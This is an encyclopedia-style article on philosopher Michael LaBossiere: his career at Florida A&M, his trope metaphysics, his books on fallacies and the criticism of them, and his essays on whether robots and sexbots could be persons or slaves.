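# Michael LaBossiere: career, books and views on artificial intelligence

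## Training, teaching and writing for the public

Michael C. LaBossiere is an American philosopher who has taught at Florida A&M University, a historically Black public university in Tallahassee, since 1993. He trained in metaphysics, the study of what exists at the most general level, and his first papers were about the nature of properties. Since the late 1990s he has written mostly for general readers, producing a magazine column, a blog, guides to fallacies (arguments whose premises fail to give their conclusions adequate support) and essays on technology. In several of those essays, he asks whether a machine could count as a person, or what dangers artificial intelligence brings.

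### Education and posts

According to his Florida A&M University faculty profile, *Michael C. LaBossiere*, he earned a BA at Marietta College in Ohio in 1987, then an MA (1991) and a PhD (1993) in philosophy at Ohio State University. The profile's list of degrees gives his BA subjects as philosophy and religion, but its biographical paragraph gives them as philosophy and political science.

He began at Florida A&M as an adjunct professor (1993–1994) and was a visiting professor in 1995–1996. The next position listed is associate professor, from 2001 to 2008, and he has been a full professor since 2009. The list shows no position between 1996 and 2001 and no assistant professorship, the usual rank below associate professor. It may be incomplete, since the profile dates the start of his career at the university to 1993 and mentions no break.

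While working on his doctorate, LaBossiere earned money by writing for role-playing game companies, including TSR, which then published Dungeons & Dragons. He still writes game material.

### Tropes and what holds them together

Philosophers have long disagreed about what two apples of exactly the same shade of red have in common. Some say the apples share a universal, a single property of redness that is wholly present in both at once. Others say each apple has its own redness, and the two rednesses merely resemble each other perfectly. A particular instance of a property, such as this apple's redness, is called a trope.

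In *Substances and Substrata* (1994), LaBossiere illustrates the difference with a sack of six marbles, an example he adapts from the philosopher Keith Campbell. All six are spherical and the same blue, but each is a different size. A believer in universals counts six objects and eight properties: one blue, one shape and six sizes. A trope theorist counts six objects and eighteen properties, because each marble has its own blueness, roundness and size.

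LaBossiere sides with tropes, and "Swapped Tropes" (1993), the earliest paper on his profile, answers an objection from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong. Suppose two marbles each have a blueness trope, and the two tropes are exactly alike. It then seems that each marble could have had the other's blueness. Yet a world in which the tropes were swapped would look and behave exactly like this one. Armstrong relied on the Eleatic principle, that only what makes a causal difference belongs in an account of what exists. He argued that the swap makes no causal difference, so a theory that allows for it includes a difference that isn't real.

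According to Anna-Sofia Maurin's *Tropes*, LaBossiere replies that the swap makes at most no *detectable* difference. Maurin thinks this shifts the burden of proof to anyone who uses swapping against tropes, who must now give a separate argument for why undetectable differences are especially hard to accept.

It is a fair point, though it may not go far enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tropes*, an entry that Maurin also wrote, mentions LaBossiere's paper as dissenting from Armstrong's argument and then explains why no instrument could register a swap. Swapping two exactly similar rednesses would have no effect on anything that happens afterwards, including inside the instrument. This is a claim about causes as well as about what people can find out, so someone who accepts the Eleatic principle will consider it sufficient proof.

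Philosophers who accept tropes disagree about what makes the blueness, roundness and size of one marble belong together. On the bundle view, a marble is nothing more than its tropes. LaBossiere's 1994 paper defends the view that there is also a substratum, which is not itself a property and binds the tropes into one thing.

He argues by elimination. A trope cannot exist by itself, he holds, because a world containing only a mass or only a pitch is implausible. So a substance, his word for a thing that can exist independently of others at its level, must consist of several tropes joined together. If one object has tropes A and B and another has C and D, the existence of the four tropes does not by itself determine which belong together, so something must group them.

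A bundle theorist could deny that this something is real. LaBossiere replies that, by a test from Plato's *Sophist*, whatever has any power to affect or be affected is real, and that binding seems to be a way of affecting.

Alternatively, the bundle theorist could say that the binder is another trope, T1, which joins A to B. But tropes cannot exist unattached, so T2 must attach T1 to A and T3 must attach it to B. T2 then needs two more binders, and so on without end. Because each joining depends on another, none ever succeeds. Even if one could, every object would need infinitely many binders, and the bundle view would lose its main attraction, economy.

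LaBossiere calls the idea that binding tropes are the only tropes that need no binding ad hoc, since the only reason to believe it is that it stops the regress. A substratum can be exempt without special pleading because it is not a trope. He admits that nobody can explain further how a substratum holds its tropes, since appealing to a binding property would restart the regress.

Much of the rest of the paper deals with old objections to substrata. Locke, Berkeley and Hume objected that people know a thing only through its properties, so a bearer of properties would be unknowable. LaBossiere borrows an answer from Descartes. If properties cannot exist without something to bind them, anyone who perceives a property can infer that something binds it.

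Another objection is that nothing distinguishes one substratum from another, since substrata have no properties of their own. He replies that every theory must at some point take the distinctness of individuals as given. If X makes a thing the individual it is, something must make X an individual too, and this chain either never ends or ends in something unexplained.

Campbell had added that a thing without properties could never be destroyed, since all causes act on properties. LaBossiere offers two possible replies and credits both to an anonymous referee. Each substratum may have one trope that it cannot lose without perishing, or it may be that no substratum can exist without tropes. He adopts the second view in his conclusion, so the smallest thing that can exist on its own is a substratum together with the tropes it binds.

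He also rejects a bad argument for substrata, the side he defends. Armstrong had argued for substrata on the grounds that tropes are too insubstantial to be the basic things of the world. LaBossiere points out that a substratum with a single mass trope is hardly more substantial than the mass trope alone, so the argument does not favour either view.

Maurin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that his position remains a minority one among trope theorists. She explains that someone who believes in universals has a reason to posit substrata, since without them two exactly similar objects would consist of the same ingredients. Tropes are already distinct from one another, so the extra category is harder to justify. She agrees, though, that the regress is probably a real problem for bundles.

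Peter Simons proposed a way around this problem in the same year as LaBossiere's paper. He suggested a core of tropes that depend on one another for their existence, so that nothing further has to tie them together. This challenges the premise LaBossiere needs most, that joining tropes always takes an additional thing. LaBossiere's only argument for that premise is Plato's test, which helps only if binding is something that gets done. If binding is simply how certain tropes exist, nothing has to bind them.

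LaBossiere published two more metaphysics papers in 1996, "Laws and Universals" and a reply to the philosopher Herbert Hochberg. The group has had a small influence on the field. PhilArchive, an online archive and index of philosophy, lists four citations for "Swapped Tropes" and one for "Laws and Universals".

### Applied papers, teaching and assessment

LaBossiere wrote on practical questions as well as metaphysics. "Body and Environment" (1994) argues that if it is wrong to pollute human bodies, it is wrong to pollute the environment, and vice versa. He supports each claim with an argument by analogy, on the grounds that the two kinds of pollution are alike in the respects that matter morally. He uses the same kind of argument throughout his later popular work.

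LaBossiere's "Cracking the Division Bell" (1996) is a philosophical critique of *The Bell Curve*, the book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that set off a long public quarrel about race and intelligence. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block summarises the book as claiming that IQ tests measure a socially important general intelligence, that this intelligence is 60 per cent heritable among white people, and that Black Americans are genetically inferior to white Americans in this respect. LaBossiere published his critique in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy*, and published "Racial Identity and Oppression" in the same journal in 1997.

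The selected publications on his profile include no further journal article until 2023, when "On Digital Souls & God's Robots" appeared in a special issue of *Divus Thomas* on artificial intelligence and theism. The academic publications listed in between are chapters in edited volumes, including two on artificial beings in 2017.

The profile lists ten courses that he has taught at Florida A&M, including logic, critical inquiry, ancient and medieval philosophy, metaphysics, ethics and aesthetics. He also facilitates the philosophy and religion unit and chairs two committees on general education, the courses that students take whatever their main subject. One of the committees measures whether students learn what those courses are meant to teach. He has also sat on statewide committees revising Florida's general education curriculum.

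The four recent talks listed on the profile, from 2021 to 2023, are all about assessment rather than philosophy. Two are about how to persuade colleagues to cooperate, and another, from 2023, is titled "Assessment on a Shoestring Budget".

He was also among the first fellows of the Hewlett Foundation Cyber Policy Institute. According to Florida A&M University, the fellowship grew out of his earlier research in the ethics of technology. The university's profile doesn't include the fellowship's date or what he did there.

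### The column, the blogs and the collections

LaBossiere began writing for a wider public in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, a British periodical that describes its readers as academics, students and the general public. PhilArchive has pieces by him from 1998 onward, starting with "Meeting Yourself" and continuing over the next four years with short articles on ghosts, endangered species and the metaphysician David Lewis.

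Pieces headed "Provocations" appear from 2003. Most are one page long, and many have a question as their title, such as whether genetic enhancement could reduce cheating in sport, whether governments have the right to monitor the internet, or whether it is immoral to spend lots of money on pets. According to LoveReading's *Books By Michael C. LaBossiere*, a bookseller's author note from his years as associate professor, the column's full name was "Philosophical Provocations" and it ran both in print and on the magazine's website.

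Continuum published *What Don't You Know?* in May 2008, with the column's name as its subtitle. It was his first philosophy book, according to *Michael LaBossiere*, a short biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks. In an endorsement for the publisher, the physicist Paul Halpern mentions gender selection, cloning, sexual inequality, violence in the media and the conduct of war among the book's subjects.

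He has written for two blogs. Talking Philosophy belonged to the magazine and appeared on its website by about 2012. A Philosopher's Blog is his own; it is on his personal website and is now also available free through Substack, a newsletter service.

Neither his university profile nor his own list of books gives a starting date for either blog, but he was blogging by 2012, when the earliest dated collection begins. It is also unclear whether Talking Philosophy is still running. The philosopher David Chalmers includes it in his list *Philosophical Weblogs*, but warns that many of the blogs there are inactive or dead. A Philosopher's Blog was active at least through 2025.

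LaBossiere turns his blog posts into books. *Philosophy Books*, the list on his website, includes one collection for 2012–2013, one for each year from 2014 to 2020, and one each for 2024 and 2025. It also includes two volumes called *Philosophical Provocations*, the fallacy books and several themed collections, such as *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs*, on technology and ethics. The electronic edition of the 2024 volume went on sale for 99 cents. LaBossiere (2024) announced the volume in *A Philosopher's Blog 2024 Available on Amazon*, promising short essays that readers could follow without a philosophy degree, on subjects from trans athletes in sport to love across possible worlds.

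LaBossiere has posted on a wide range of subjects, including vaccine refusal, university tenure, time travel, and what makes Spider-Man the same character from one fictional universe to the next. Some posts do little more than analyze a problem. In an essay on psychohistory, Isaac Asimov's fictional science of predicting whole societies, he discusses three obstacles: incomplete data, the difficulty of building a good model, and limited computing power. He argues that free will need not make such prediction impossible, because people who choose freely can still behave in statistically regular ways.

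Elsewhere LaBossiere gives a brief practical argument that he should believe in free will. If he has it, the belief is true, and if he lacks it, he had no choice about what to believe. This does not show that free will exists, and he acknowledges that he sees little more to say on the matter.

LaBossiere usually presents an analogy, then an objection and a reply. He first wrote about remote-controlled beetles in 2012 and later returned to them. Engineers had fitted live beetles with electronic backpacks wired to their muscles and nerves, so an operator could steer them in flight. LaBossiere separates two worries. One is that altering the animal is unnatural, which he sets aside because it would need an account of what "natural" means.

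The other is that steering a beetle enslaves it. He compares this to the Borg of *Star Trek* and the Cybermen of *Doctor Who*, who use technology to take over human beings, which viewers have no doubt is wrong. He then considers the counterargument that these are only beetles, that their short lives do not amount to much, and that a useful beetle would at least get food and protection. He replies that the Borg could make the same case for enslaving people.

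The reply is neat, but it answers only half of the objection. The Borg could promise food and protection, but they could not truthfully say that human lives do not amount to much, and most people would rely on that part of the defence. He does not say what a beetle has to lose, which he would need to do to answer the rest of the objection.

He then imagines the technique spreading from beetles to birds, to rats, cats and dogs, and finally to humans. But he says people could stop well before they reached humans, and he does not want to commit the slippery slope fallacy, which is to treat a first step as though it made the last one inevitable.

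## Books on fallacies, from a 1995 tutorial to "110 Fallacies"

Before he had a column or a blog, LaBossiere wrote Fallacy Tutorial Pro 3.0, a Macintosh program that covers 42 fallacies, including the slippery slope. He has been expanding the text ever since. It grew from 59 pages in the first version he sold as an e-book to more than 500 in the latest, which explains more fully how an argument can go wrong.

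### Editions and readers

The Nizkor Project, a website that rebuts Holocaust denial, posted the program's text online as *Fallacies* (1995), with LaBossiere's permission. The date comes from the copyright notice, so Nizkor may have posted the text later. Matteo Dell'Amico translated it into Italian.

LaBossiere also gave the text away himself. He let anyone copy *A Fallacy Recognition Handbook* (2002) for personal or educational use, as long as they did not alter it or charge more than the normal cost of distribution. The introduction has the same definitions as the 1995 text, but "Bandwagon" has become "Peer Pressure", and the handbook has a 43rd entry, "Who is to Say?", which he later dropped. By September 2010 he was offering a free PDF of 42 fallacies. *A Smorgasbord of Fallacies* (2010), a post for lawyers on The Better Chancery Practice Blog, recommends the PDF for finding flaws in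 an opponent's argument.

The Kindle edition of *42 Fallacies* came out on 4 November 2010, according to Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. A paperback followed in March 2013.

The sequel, "30 More Fallacies", probably came out by the end of 2011, though LaBossiere gives no dates for his fallacy books in *Philosophy Books*. In December 2011 a Goodreads reviewer was looking forward to a sequel, but called it "20 More Fallacies". The sequel came out before "76 Fallacies", which combines the two earlier books and adds a section on formal fallacies. "76 Fallacies" appeared on 17 July 2012, according to Goodreads' page on *76 Fallacies*.

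*110 Fallacies* (2023) has a 2022 copyright date. The 2023 version is a "rattlesnake edition", free to Florida A&M employees, students and alumni. Everyone else can buy the book on Amazon. The contents page lists 107 informal and three formal fallacies, but LaBossiere gives the total as 109 in his introduction.

These texts have long had readers, but it is hard to say how many. In April 2025, the free "Forty Two Fallacies" was still the only entry under "Book" in *Sources & Resources*, a reading list on the Fallacy Files, a reference site about fallacies. On Goodreads, 153 people had rated "76 Fallacies", 97 of them with four or five stars. Reviewers of "42 Fallacies" liked its examples and consistent layout, but some complained about typos and repetition.

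There is less evidence that teachers use the books. One Goodreads review of "42 Fallacies" is just the words "required reading", which could mean that a course assigned the book or that everyone should read it. LaBossiere's students can get the free university edition, but that does not mean any course assigns it.

### Definitions and two examples

LaBossiere's basic definitions have changed little since 1995. An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises offered as reasons for it. In a deductive argument, the premises should support the conclusion completely. The argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

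The premises of an inductive argument should give its conclusion some but not complete support. Such an argument is strong if true premises would make its conclusion likely. Strength, unlike validity, comes in degrees.

LaBossiere distinguishes a fallacy, which is an error in reasoning, from an error of fact. Someone who thinks Columbus is the capital of the United States has a fact wrong but has not necessarily reasoned badly. In 2023 he compared the two errors to mistakes in balancing a chequebook, where a person can enter the wrong amount for a cheque, or enter every amount correctly and add them up wrongly. He avoids calling false beliefs fallacies, but does not think that people who do so are misusing the word.

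LaBossiere's standard example of a deductive fallacy is an argument about Portland, Maine: if Portland is the capital of Maine, then it is in Maine; it is in Maine; therefore it is the capital. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because the capital is Augusta. The argument fails because a city can be in Maine without being its capital.

The pattern is "if P, then Q; Q; therefore P". Logicians call this affirming the consequent, the consequent being the part after "then". LaBossiere calls it the "evil twin" of a valid pattern, "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q". An argument from the premise that Portland is the capital to the conclusion that it is in Maine would be valid but unsound, because the premise is false.

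As an example of an inductive fallacy, he imagines a newcomer to Ohio who sees one white squirrel and concludes that all Ohio squirrels are white, though white ones are very rare there. This is a hasty generalization, a conclusion about a whole population drawn from too small a sample.

The 1995 definition does not quite fit this example. LaBossiere wrote then that the premises of an inductive fallacy, even if true, would not make the conclusion more likely. But seeing one white squirrel makes it slightly more likely that all squirrels are white, if only because it rules out that none are. In 2023 he called an inductive argument weak if its conclusion is still unlikely given the premises, and the squirrel argument is weak by that test.

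He also explains in 2023 that a larger sample gives a smaller margin of error. If six of the ten Florida voters in a survey favour the Republican, the margin is about 30 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 30 to 90 per cent. With 100 voters the margin falls to about 10 points, and with 1,000 to about 3. A less varied population needs a smaller sample, so a few mice might be enough if they are all clones.

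### What changed by 2023

In "110 Fallacies", LaBossiere separates patterns of reasoning that are always bad from good patterns used badly. He calls a pattern a structural fallacy if every argument that follows it is bad. Affirming the consequent is one, and so is the ad hominem, which rejects a claim because of something about the person who makes it. His example is the argument that Dave must be wrong when he says a tax cut for businesses will be good for everyone, because Dave owns a business.

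LaBossiere calls hasty generalization a criteria fallacy. In both hasty and good generalizations, the premise is that a certain percentage of observed cases have some feature, and the conclusion is that about the same percentage of all cases do. Every opinion poll relies on this pattern. A reader has to look at the sample to tell whether a generalization is hasty.

LaBossiere illustrates this with his own experience. Shortly before he left Maine for college in Ohio, a car with an Ohio licence plate forced him off the road while he was cycling, which made him worry about Ohio drivers. Soon after he arrived, another car chased him and his running coach onto a pavement. He thinks it was still hasty to conclude that Ohio drivers were a danger to him. After eight years of similar incidents, he believes he was justified in concluding that a significant number of them, though not most, were dangerous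 to runners and cyclists. He cannot say which incident made that conclusion justified.

He adds a third category, method fallacies, for tactics that are not arguments. For example, a senator asked about profiting from inside knowledge might reply that he is working hard on climate change. This is a red herring, a change of subject to avoid the question. It has no premises, so it does not fit the definition of a fallacy as an argument whose premises give its conclusion too little support. LaBossiere accepts the wider use of the word and says that no official body decides what counts as a fallacy.

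By 2012, LaBossiere had added to his 1995 list the "fallacy fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because someone has given a bad argument for it. He illustrates the mistake with an argument of the same form as the Portland one, which concludes that Washington, D.C. is the American capital because it would have to be in the country if it were the capital, and it is in the country. The reasoning is equally bad, but the conclusion is true. Someone who knows only that an argument is fallacious should suspend judgement about its conclusion.

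The 2023 book also has new pages on bad faith, which LaBossiere defines as arguing with the intent to mislead, whether by lying, using fallacies on purpose, or using rhetoric in place of reasons. People who reason badly or get their facts wrong are still arguing in good faith if they are trying to give good reasons. Claims made in bad faith can still be true, and he calls it the "bad faith fallacy" to assume they are false.

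He thinks it is reasonable to stop listening to people who often argue this way, just as it is reasonable to drop a friend who turns out to have been pretending. But he warns against ignoring those with political influence, because they can affect other people's lives through the laws they pass.

One tactic he describes is hijacking, in which someone pretends to accept an opponent's principle to use it against them. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might pretend to agree with opponents of vaccine mandates that people have a right to control their own bodies, and then argue that this right covers abortion. LaBossiere says the logical error is to treat the conclusion as true because the opponent accepts the principle, when the principle itself might be false. He considers the pretence dishonest, but not the logical error.

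### Whether the labels fit real arguments

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) criticize lists like LaBossiere's in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, using a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined as a strict pattern in which the conclusion is supposed to follow with certainty, it is easy to show that the pattern is invalid, but people hardly ever argue that way. If the definition is looser, it covers many real arguments, but some of those are good, and whether a particular one is good depends on circumstances that the label leaves out.

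They apply this to *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. A person who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom may reasonably suspect the mushroom. A person who recovers from a cold three days after taking a homeopathic pill has much less reason to credit the pill, because colds get better anyway and there is no plausible way for the pill to work. Both arguments infer a cause from the order of events, but background knowledge about mushrooms, colds and homeopathy makes the first more reasonable.

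LaBossiere's category of criteria fallacies largely answers this objection. He agrees that good and bad generalizations have the same form, and he compares judging inductive arguments to judging figure skating, where the best and worst performances are easy to spot but people can reasonably disagree about the rest. He also tells readers what to check. The 2002 handbook, for instance, lists six conditions for trusting an authority, including that the person has enough expertise, is not significantly biased, and is speaking on a subject where experts largely agree.

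Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that people who suspect an ad hominem should ask what would make the personal fact relevant, instead of announcing a fallacy.

His structural fallacies are harder to defend. Boudry and colleagues point out that it is sensible to be wary of medical researchers paid by drug companies, or of a witness who shares an interest with the defendant. LaBossiere agrees about witnesses. He says a lawyer who shows that a witness has a bad motive commits a fallacy only if the lawyer concludes that the testimony must be false. So the pattern he condemns is narrower than the label "ad hominem" suggests. It includes deciding that Dave is wrong because he owns a business, but not checking his figures for that reason.

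That makes his definition correct, but it applies only to people who draw the extreme conclusion. Boudry and colleagues think such people are rare, citing experiments by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford which suggest that people can reliably tell strong and weak versions of these arguments apart. Boudry reports in *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"* (2018) that readers disagreed, writing of "abundant evidence" for fallacies, and that the sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to get out more. Neither side in this exchange counts how often people commit fallacies in ordinary debate.

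LaBossiere says that real fallacies rarely match the forms in his book exactly, because people who commit fallacies by accident are reasoning carelessly and people who commit them on purpose try to hide it. Boudry and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that most speakers mean something weaker and more reasonable than the textbook form. LaBossiere's own advice supports their explanation. He tells readers to follow the principle of charity, which means taking an opponent's argument in its strongest plausible version, and that version will often not be a fallacy.

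Even an argument that affirms the consequent can be reasonable. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion whose title is unrelated to LaBossiere's entry, Boudry discusses a person who sees a wet street and concludes that it has probably rained. The argument has the same form as the Portland one, but its conclusion is reasonable because rain is the usual explanation for a wet street. Being in Maine, by contrast, is very poor evidence that a town is the state capital.

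LaBossiere could reply that an argument is deductive only if its premises are meant to give complete support, so a person who says "probably" has not committed a deductive fallacy. This is a good reply, but it weakens his claim that readers can spot a formal fallacy from its pattern alone, because they first have to work out how certain the speaker meant to be.

Boudry also complains that people who learn the lists start to see fallacies where there are none. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)* (2026), he recalls asking his students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see them everywhere, but most of their examples did not hold up. Stephen Downes, who has also taught and written about fallacies, largely agrees, but instead of giving up the subject he changed how he teaches it, and warns students that the signs of a fallacy are often misleading.

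LaBossiere gives similar warnings. He notes good arguments that readers might mistake for fallacies, and says the burden of proof is generally on the person who alleges a fallacy. A student who understood his fallacy fallacy would also not conclude that a newspaper's claim was false just because the argument for it was bad. But this would not help students who, like Boudry's, had misjudged the argument.

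## When a machine would count as a person

Many of LaBossiere's arguments about robots rely on analogy, as did his earlier ones about pollution. The most important compares a machine that behaves like a person with human beings, whom everyone assumes to have minds. He has used it for years in blog posts about slavery, sex and infidelity.

### Robots in his writing

LaBossiere wrote *Sexbots, Killbots & Virtual Dogs* for readers with no background in philosophy or technology. Its short essays also deal with asteroid mining. Its publication year is uncertain, but it came out after 2009, because its author note mentions an injury from that year.

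LaBossiere published two chapters on artificial beings in 2017. According to Florida A&M University, one appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, from Oxford University Press. The other, "Digital Tears Fell from Her Virtual Eyes", is about beings that exist only inside a computer and appeared in *Experience Machines*, Mark Silcox's collection on virtual worlds. The subtitle of his 2023 article, *On digital souls & "God's" robots*, refers to the possibility of immortality.

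Around December 2024, LaBossiere posted essays on robot slavery, whether sex with a robot is cheating, virtual people and AI art. He posted *Alternative AI Doomsday*, his essay on a profit-seeking AI, at about the same time.

Two other blog essays on sexbots are harder to date. In one, LaBossiere recalls that an episode of *Almost Human*, a television series that ran from 2013 to 2014, led him to revisit the subject "many years ago". He was probably reworking a post from that time, so some of these ideas are older than the current versions of the essays.

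The question is much older. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, traces it through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". In the play, a Humanity League objects to the exploitation of robots, and one reformer wants people to treat them like human beings. Academic work on the subject goes back at least to a 1964 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

### Matching machines with familiar beings

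A being has moral status if it can itself be wronged. Someone who scratches a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car. A person, as the term is used here, is a being with the full moral status usually given to adult humans, whatever it is made of. A dog may have some moral status without being a person.

In "Testing the Moral Status of Artificial Beings," his chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, LaBossiere proposes devising tests to match an artificial being with an existing one, then giving both the same moral status. This would let people use the results of centuries of discussion about what they owe to humans and animals. A machine that matched a dog, for example, would get whatever consideration a dog deserves.

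The right test depends on what gives a being its status. LaBossiere cites Kant as an example of a philosopher who bases status on reason, and John Stuart Mill as one who bases it on feeling. A machine that reasoned well but felt nothing would have a strong claim to status if reason is the basis, but none if feeling is.

LaBossiere accepts that any test will leave room for doubt. He gives three arguments for presuming that a being has moral status when its status is uncertain, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. Anyone who wanted to treat the being as a thing would have to justify doing so.

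Courts presume innocence partly because it seems worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. The parallel holds only if it is also worse to treat a person as a thing than to treat a thing as a person. In *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs*, a student essay for a 2023 Oxford prize, Samuel Iglesias argues that treating a thing as a person would be very harmful. People who took a program's complaints seriously would be easy to manipulate. Researchers might have to give up realistic simulations of societies, and humanity might owe most of its resources to digital minds with a greater capacity for pleasure.

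Iglesias mentions a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the chat program LaMDA was conscious, after it produced sentences about a fear of being turned off. None of this shows that machines lack moral status, but a presumption is a rule for acting under doubt, so the consequences of being wrong in either direction matter.

Other philosophers have since proposed similar comparisons. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, John Danaher discusses Henry Shevlin's view that a robot deserves recognition if it is cognitively equivalent to a being that already has it. Danaher had earlier defended behavioural equivalence, which requires only that the robot consistently act like such a being. LaBossiere's blog essays are closer to Danaher's view.

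### Whether a machine could be a slave

LaBossiere begins his essay on robot slavery by defining slavery as the ownership of one person by another. He rejects the idea that slavery is forced labour without pay, because some slaves earned wages and bought their freedom with them. The Ottoman Empire paid its Janissaries, slave soldiers who ranked above many free subjects. He also denies that slaves must be powerless, since the Mamluks, another group of slave soldiers, had considerable power, while many free people have little.

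LaBossiere does not regard everything people own as a slave. His running shoes, for example, lack the necessary moral status. He thinks it is wrong to treat animals as property, but in most cases he would not call it slavery. He compares this with religious freedom. Denying a dog freedom of religion does not oppress it, because it could never exercise that freedom, although confining it cruelly can wrong it.

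The definition in LaBossiere's slavery essay does not fit well with his essay on remote-controlled beetles, where he worries that steering a beetle enslaves it. By that definition, a beetle almost certainly cannot be a slave, so "enslaves" would have to be a metaphor.

LaBossiere next has to decide who is a person, which he says he can do without defining the word. He starts from the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can observe another being's thoughts or feelings directly, so everyone has to infer them. He argues by analogy that other humans are persons because they act as he does and he is a person.

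LaBossiere says that to be consistent, he must reason about anything else that acts as he does, including a machine, in the same way he reasons about other humans. He has not cut open the people he meets, so for all he knows some of them are machines, and it would still seem reasonable to regard them as people. He concludes that he should judge a being by how it functions. If a machine could consistently do what he can, it would deserve to be regarded as a person for the same reason that other humans do. Such a machine could also be a slave, if a human person can be one.

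This conclusion is about what it would be reasonable to believe, and it does not establish that the machine would actually be a person. When LaBossiere considers whether it would be, he replies that the same question arises about humans. He makes a similar qualification in the essay on infidelity, where he says that sex with a robot that passed for a person would be cheating "as far as we knew".

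In the sexbot essays, LaBossiere uses a more specific test, taken from Descartes. Descartes thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but could never arrange its words to answer whatever anyone said to it. In 1950 Alan Turing turned this into a test for computers, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a human or a machine. In LaBossiere's version, if something can really talk, it is reasonable to regard it as a person.

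LaBossiere rejects the objection that a talking robot is still only a thing, because he thinks its intelligence matters, not whether it contains silicon or carbon. Another objection is that the robot merely acts as though it were self-aware. He returns to the problem of other minds and replies that nobody can rule this out for humans either.

Turing had given much the same answer. According to *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, he said that people follow a "polite convention" of assuming that everyone who seems to be thinking is, and that they should extend it to machines. Turing also suggested that God might give a soul to a sufficiently advanced machine, but LaBossiere says there is no evidence that humans have souls and that there will be none for robots either.

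LaBossiere points out that a company selling robot companions wants them to be as human as possible, but if it succeeded completely, selling or owning them would be immoral. He is also not persuaded that it would be better for cruel people to abuse such robots than to abuse humans, since the robots would be persons too.

### Sexbots that are only objects

LaBossiere thinks existing sexbots are objects, so people cannot wrong them or cheat on a partner with them. Someone who had promised not to use a sexbot would be wrong to break the promise, but doing so would not be infidelity.

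He still finds a possible reason in Kant to limit how people treat them. Kant thought animals were mere means because they lack reason and so cannot choose to follow the moral law. He also thought people have no direct duties to them. Yet he thought it wrong to shoot a faithful old dog that had become a burden, because the cruelty would damage the owner's humanity, which the owner needs in dealing with other people. This is an indirect duty, because it concerns the dog but is owed to human beings. Kant encouraged kindness to animals for the same reason, and praised Leibniz for handling a worm gently.

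LaBossiere asks whether sexbots are more like animals or more like stones in this respect. By Kant's argument, it would be wrong to treat a sexbot cruelly if doing so made someone crueller to people, and there would be reason to use one in some other way if that made the person kinder. He also considers whether any sexual use would be damaging, and compares this possibility with the claim that pornography leads viewers to treat people badly.

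His 2017 chapter on virtual beings applies Kant's treatment of animals to computer-generated characters. This approach has a practical advantage over the language test because it applies to machines and characters that nobody thinks have minds. But it depends on the factual claim that habits formed in treating them carry over to how we treat people, and the sexbot essay gives no evidence for that claim. Sexbots do seem more like dogs than stones, since their makers design them to resemble people, but this only makes the claim more plausible.

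LaBossiere also discusses robots that are more than objects but less than persons, as he thinks animals are. He suggests that someone who *believes* a robot is enough like a person may be cheating by having sex with it. He compares this to taking something in the belief that it is theft, which is wrong even if it turns out not to be theft. The comparison suggests that what a robot is matters as well as how it seems, so it matters how reliable his test would be.

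### Shared biology and faked feelings

LaBossiere's books on fallacies suggest a problem with inferring minds from behaviour. In one of his examples, a newcomer to Ohio sees a white squirrel and wrongly concludes that all squirrels are white. People know only their own minds directly, so they also generalize from a single case if they conclude that everything that acts as they do has a mind. His example of cloned mice offers a defence, since a tiny sample may be enough if the population hardly varies. Humans are not clones, but they have the same kind of brain and a common evolutionary history, which makes it more reasonable to generalize from one human to the rest. This defence does not extend to machines, which share neither.

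LaBossiere would reply that he has never looked inside the people he meets. But he has very good reason to believe that they have brains, because surgeons find brains when they open people's skulls, and nobody has yet built a robot that could pass for a human in person. He cannot be certain, but by his own account an inductive argument only has to make its conclusion likely. If a friend turned out to be a machine, that would be new evidence, and it could be reasonable to become less confident that the friend had feelings.

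Iglesias argues that consciousness comes from causal mechanisms in the brain, and that anything that duplicated them could be conscious. An artificial brain might do so, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without living tissue. He denies only that a computer can become conscious by running a program. The same program could run on a network of water pipes, he says, and still respond to an insult with words of outrage. LaBossiere says it would be prejudice to favour the organic over the electronic, but Iglesias does not do this.

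Iglesias admits, though, that nobody yet knows how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it hard to be sure that computers lack whatever is needed. Brookings makes a related point, that how neurons could give rise to experience is just as puzzling as how silicon chips could. Shared biology is a good reason to be more confident that other humans have minds than that machines do, but a much weaker reason to be confident that no computer has one.

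LaBossiere himself raises another difficulty in one of his essays on AI art, which is that emotions are easier to fake than intelligence. He argues that consistently faking intelligence would take intelligence or something equivalent. If someone "faked" repairing vehicles and the repairs always worked, it would be odd to deny that the person had the skill. But an actor or a sociopath can use an understanding of feelings to display ones they don't have, and a capable machine might do the same.

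Even the claim about intelligence needs some qualification. In a later essay on automation, LaBossiere describes unskilled workers who follow a script to do a job as if they had the skill for it. He compares them to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. But the workers can do this only while the script covers the situation, and Descartes was asking for a machine that could answer anything.

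The point about emotions is more damaging because, if LaBossiere is right, a conversation can be good evidence of reason, which matters to Kant, but only poor evidence of pleasure or pain, which matter to Mill. In the essay on infidelity, he suggests that a fuller test of personhood might look for emotions and self-awareness. But if that test relied on behaviour, it would still be hard to tell real emotions from fake ones.

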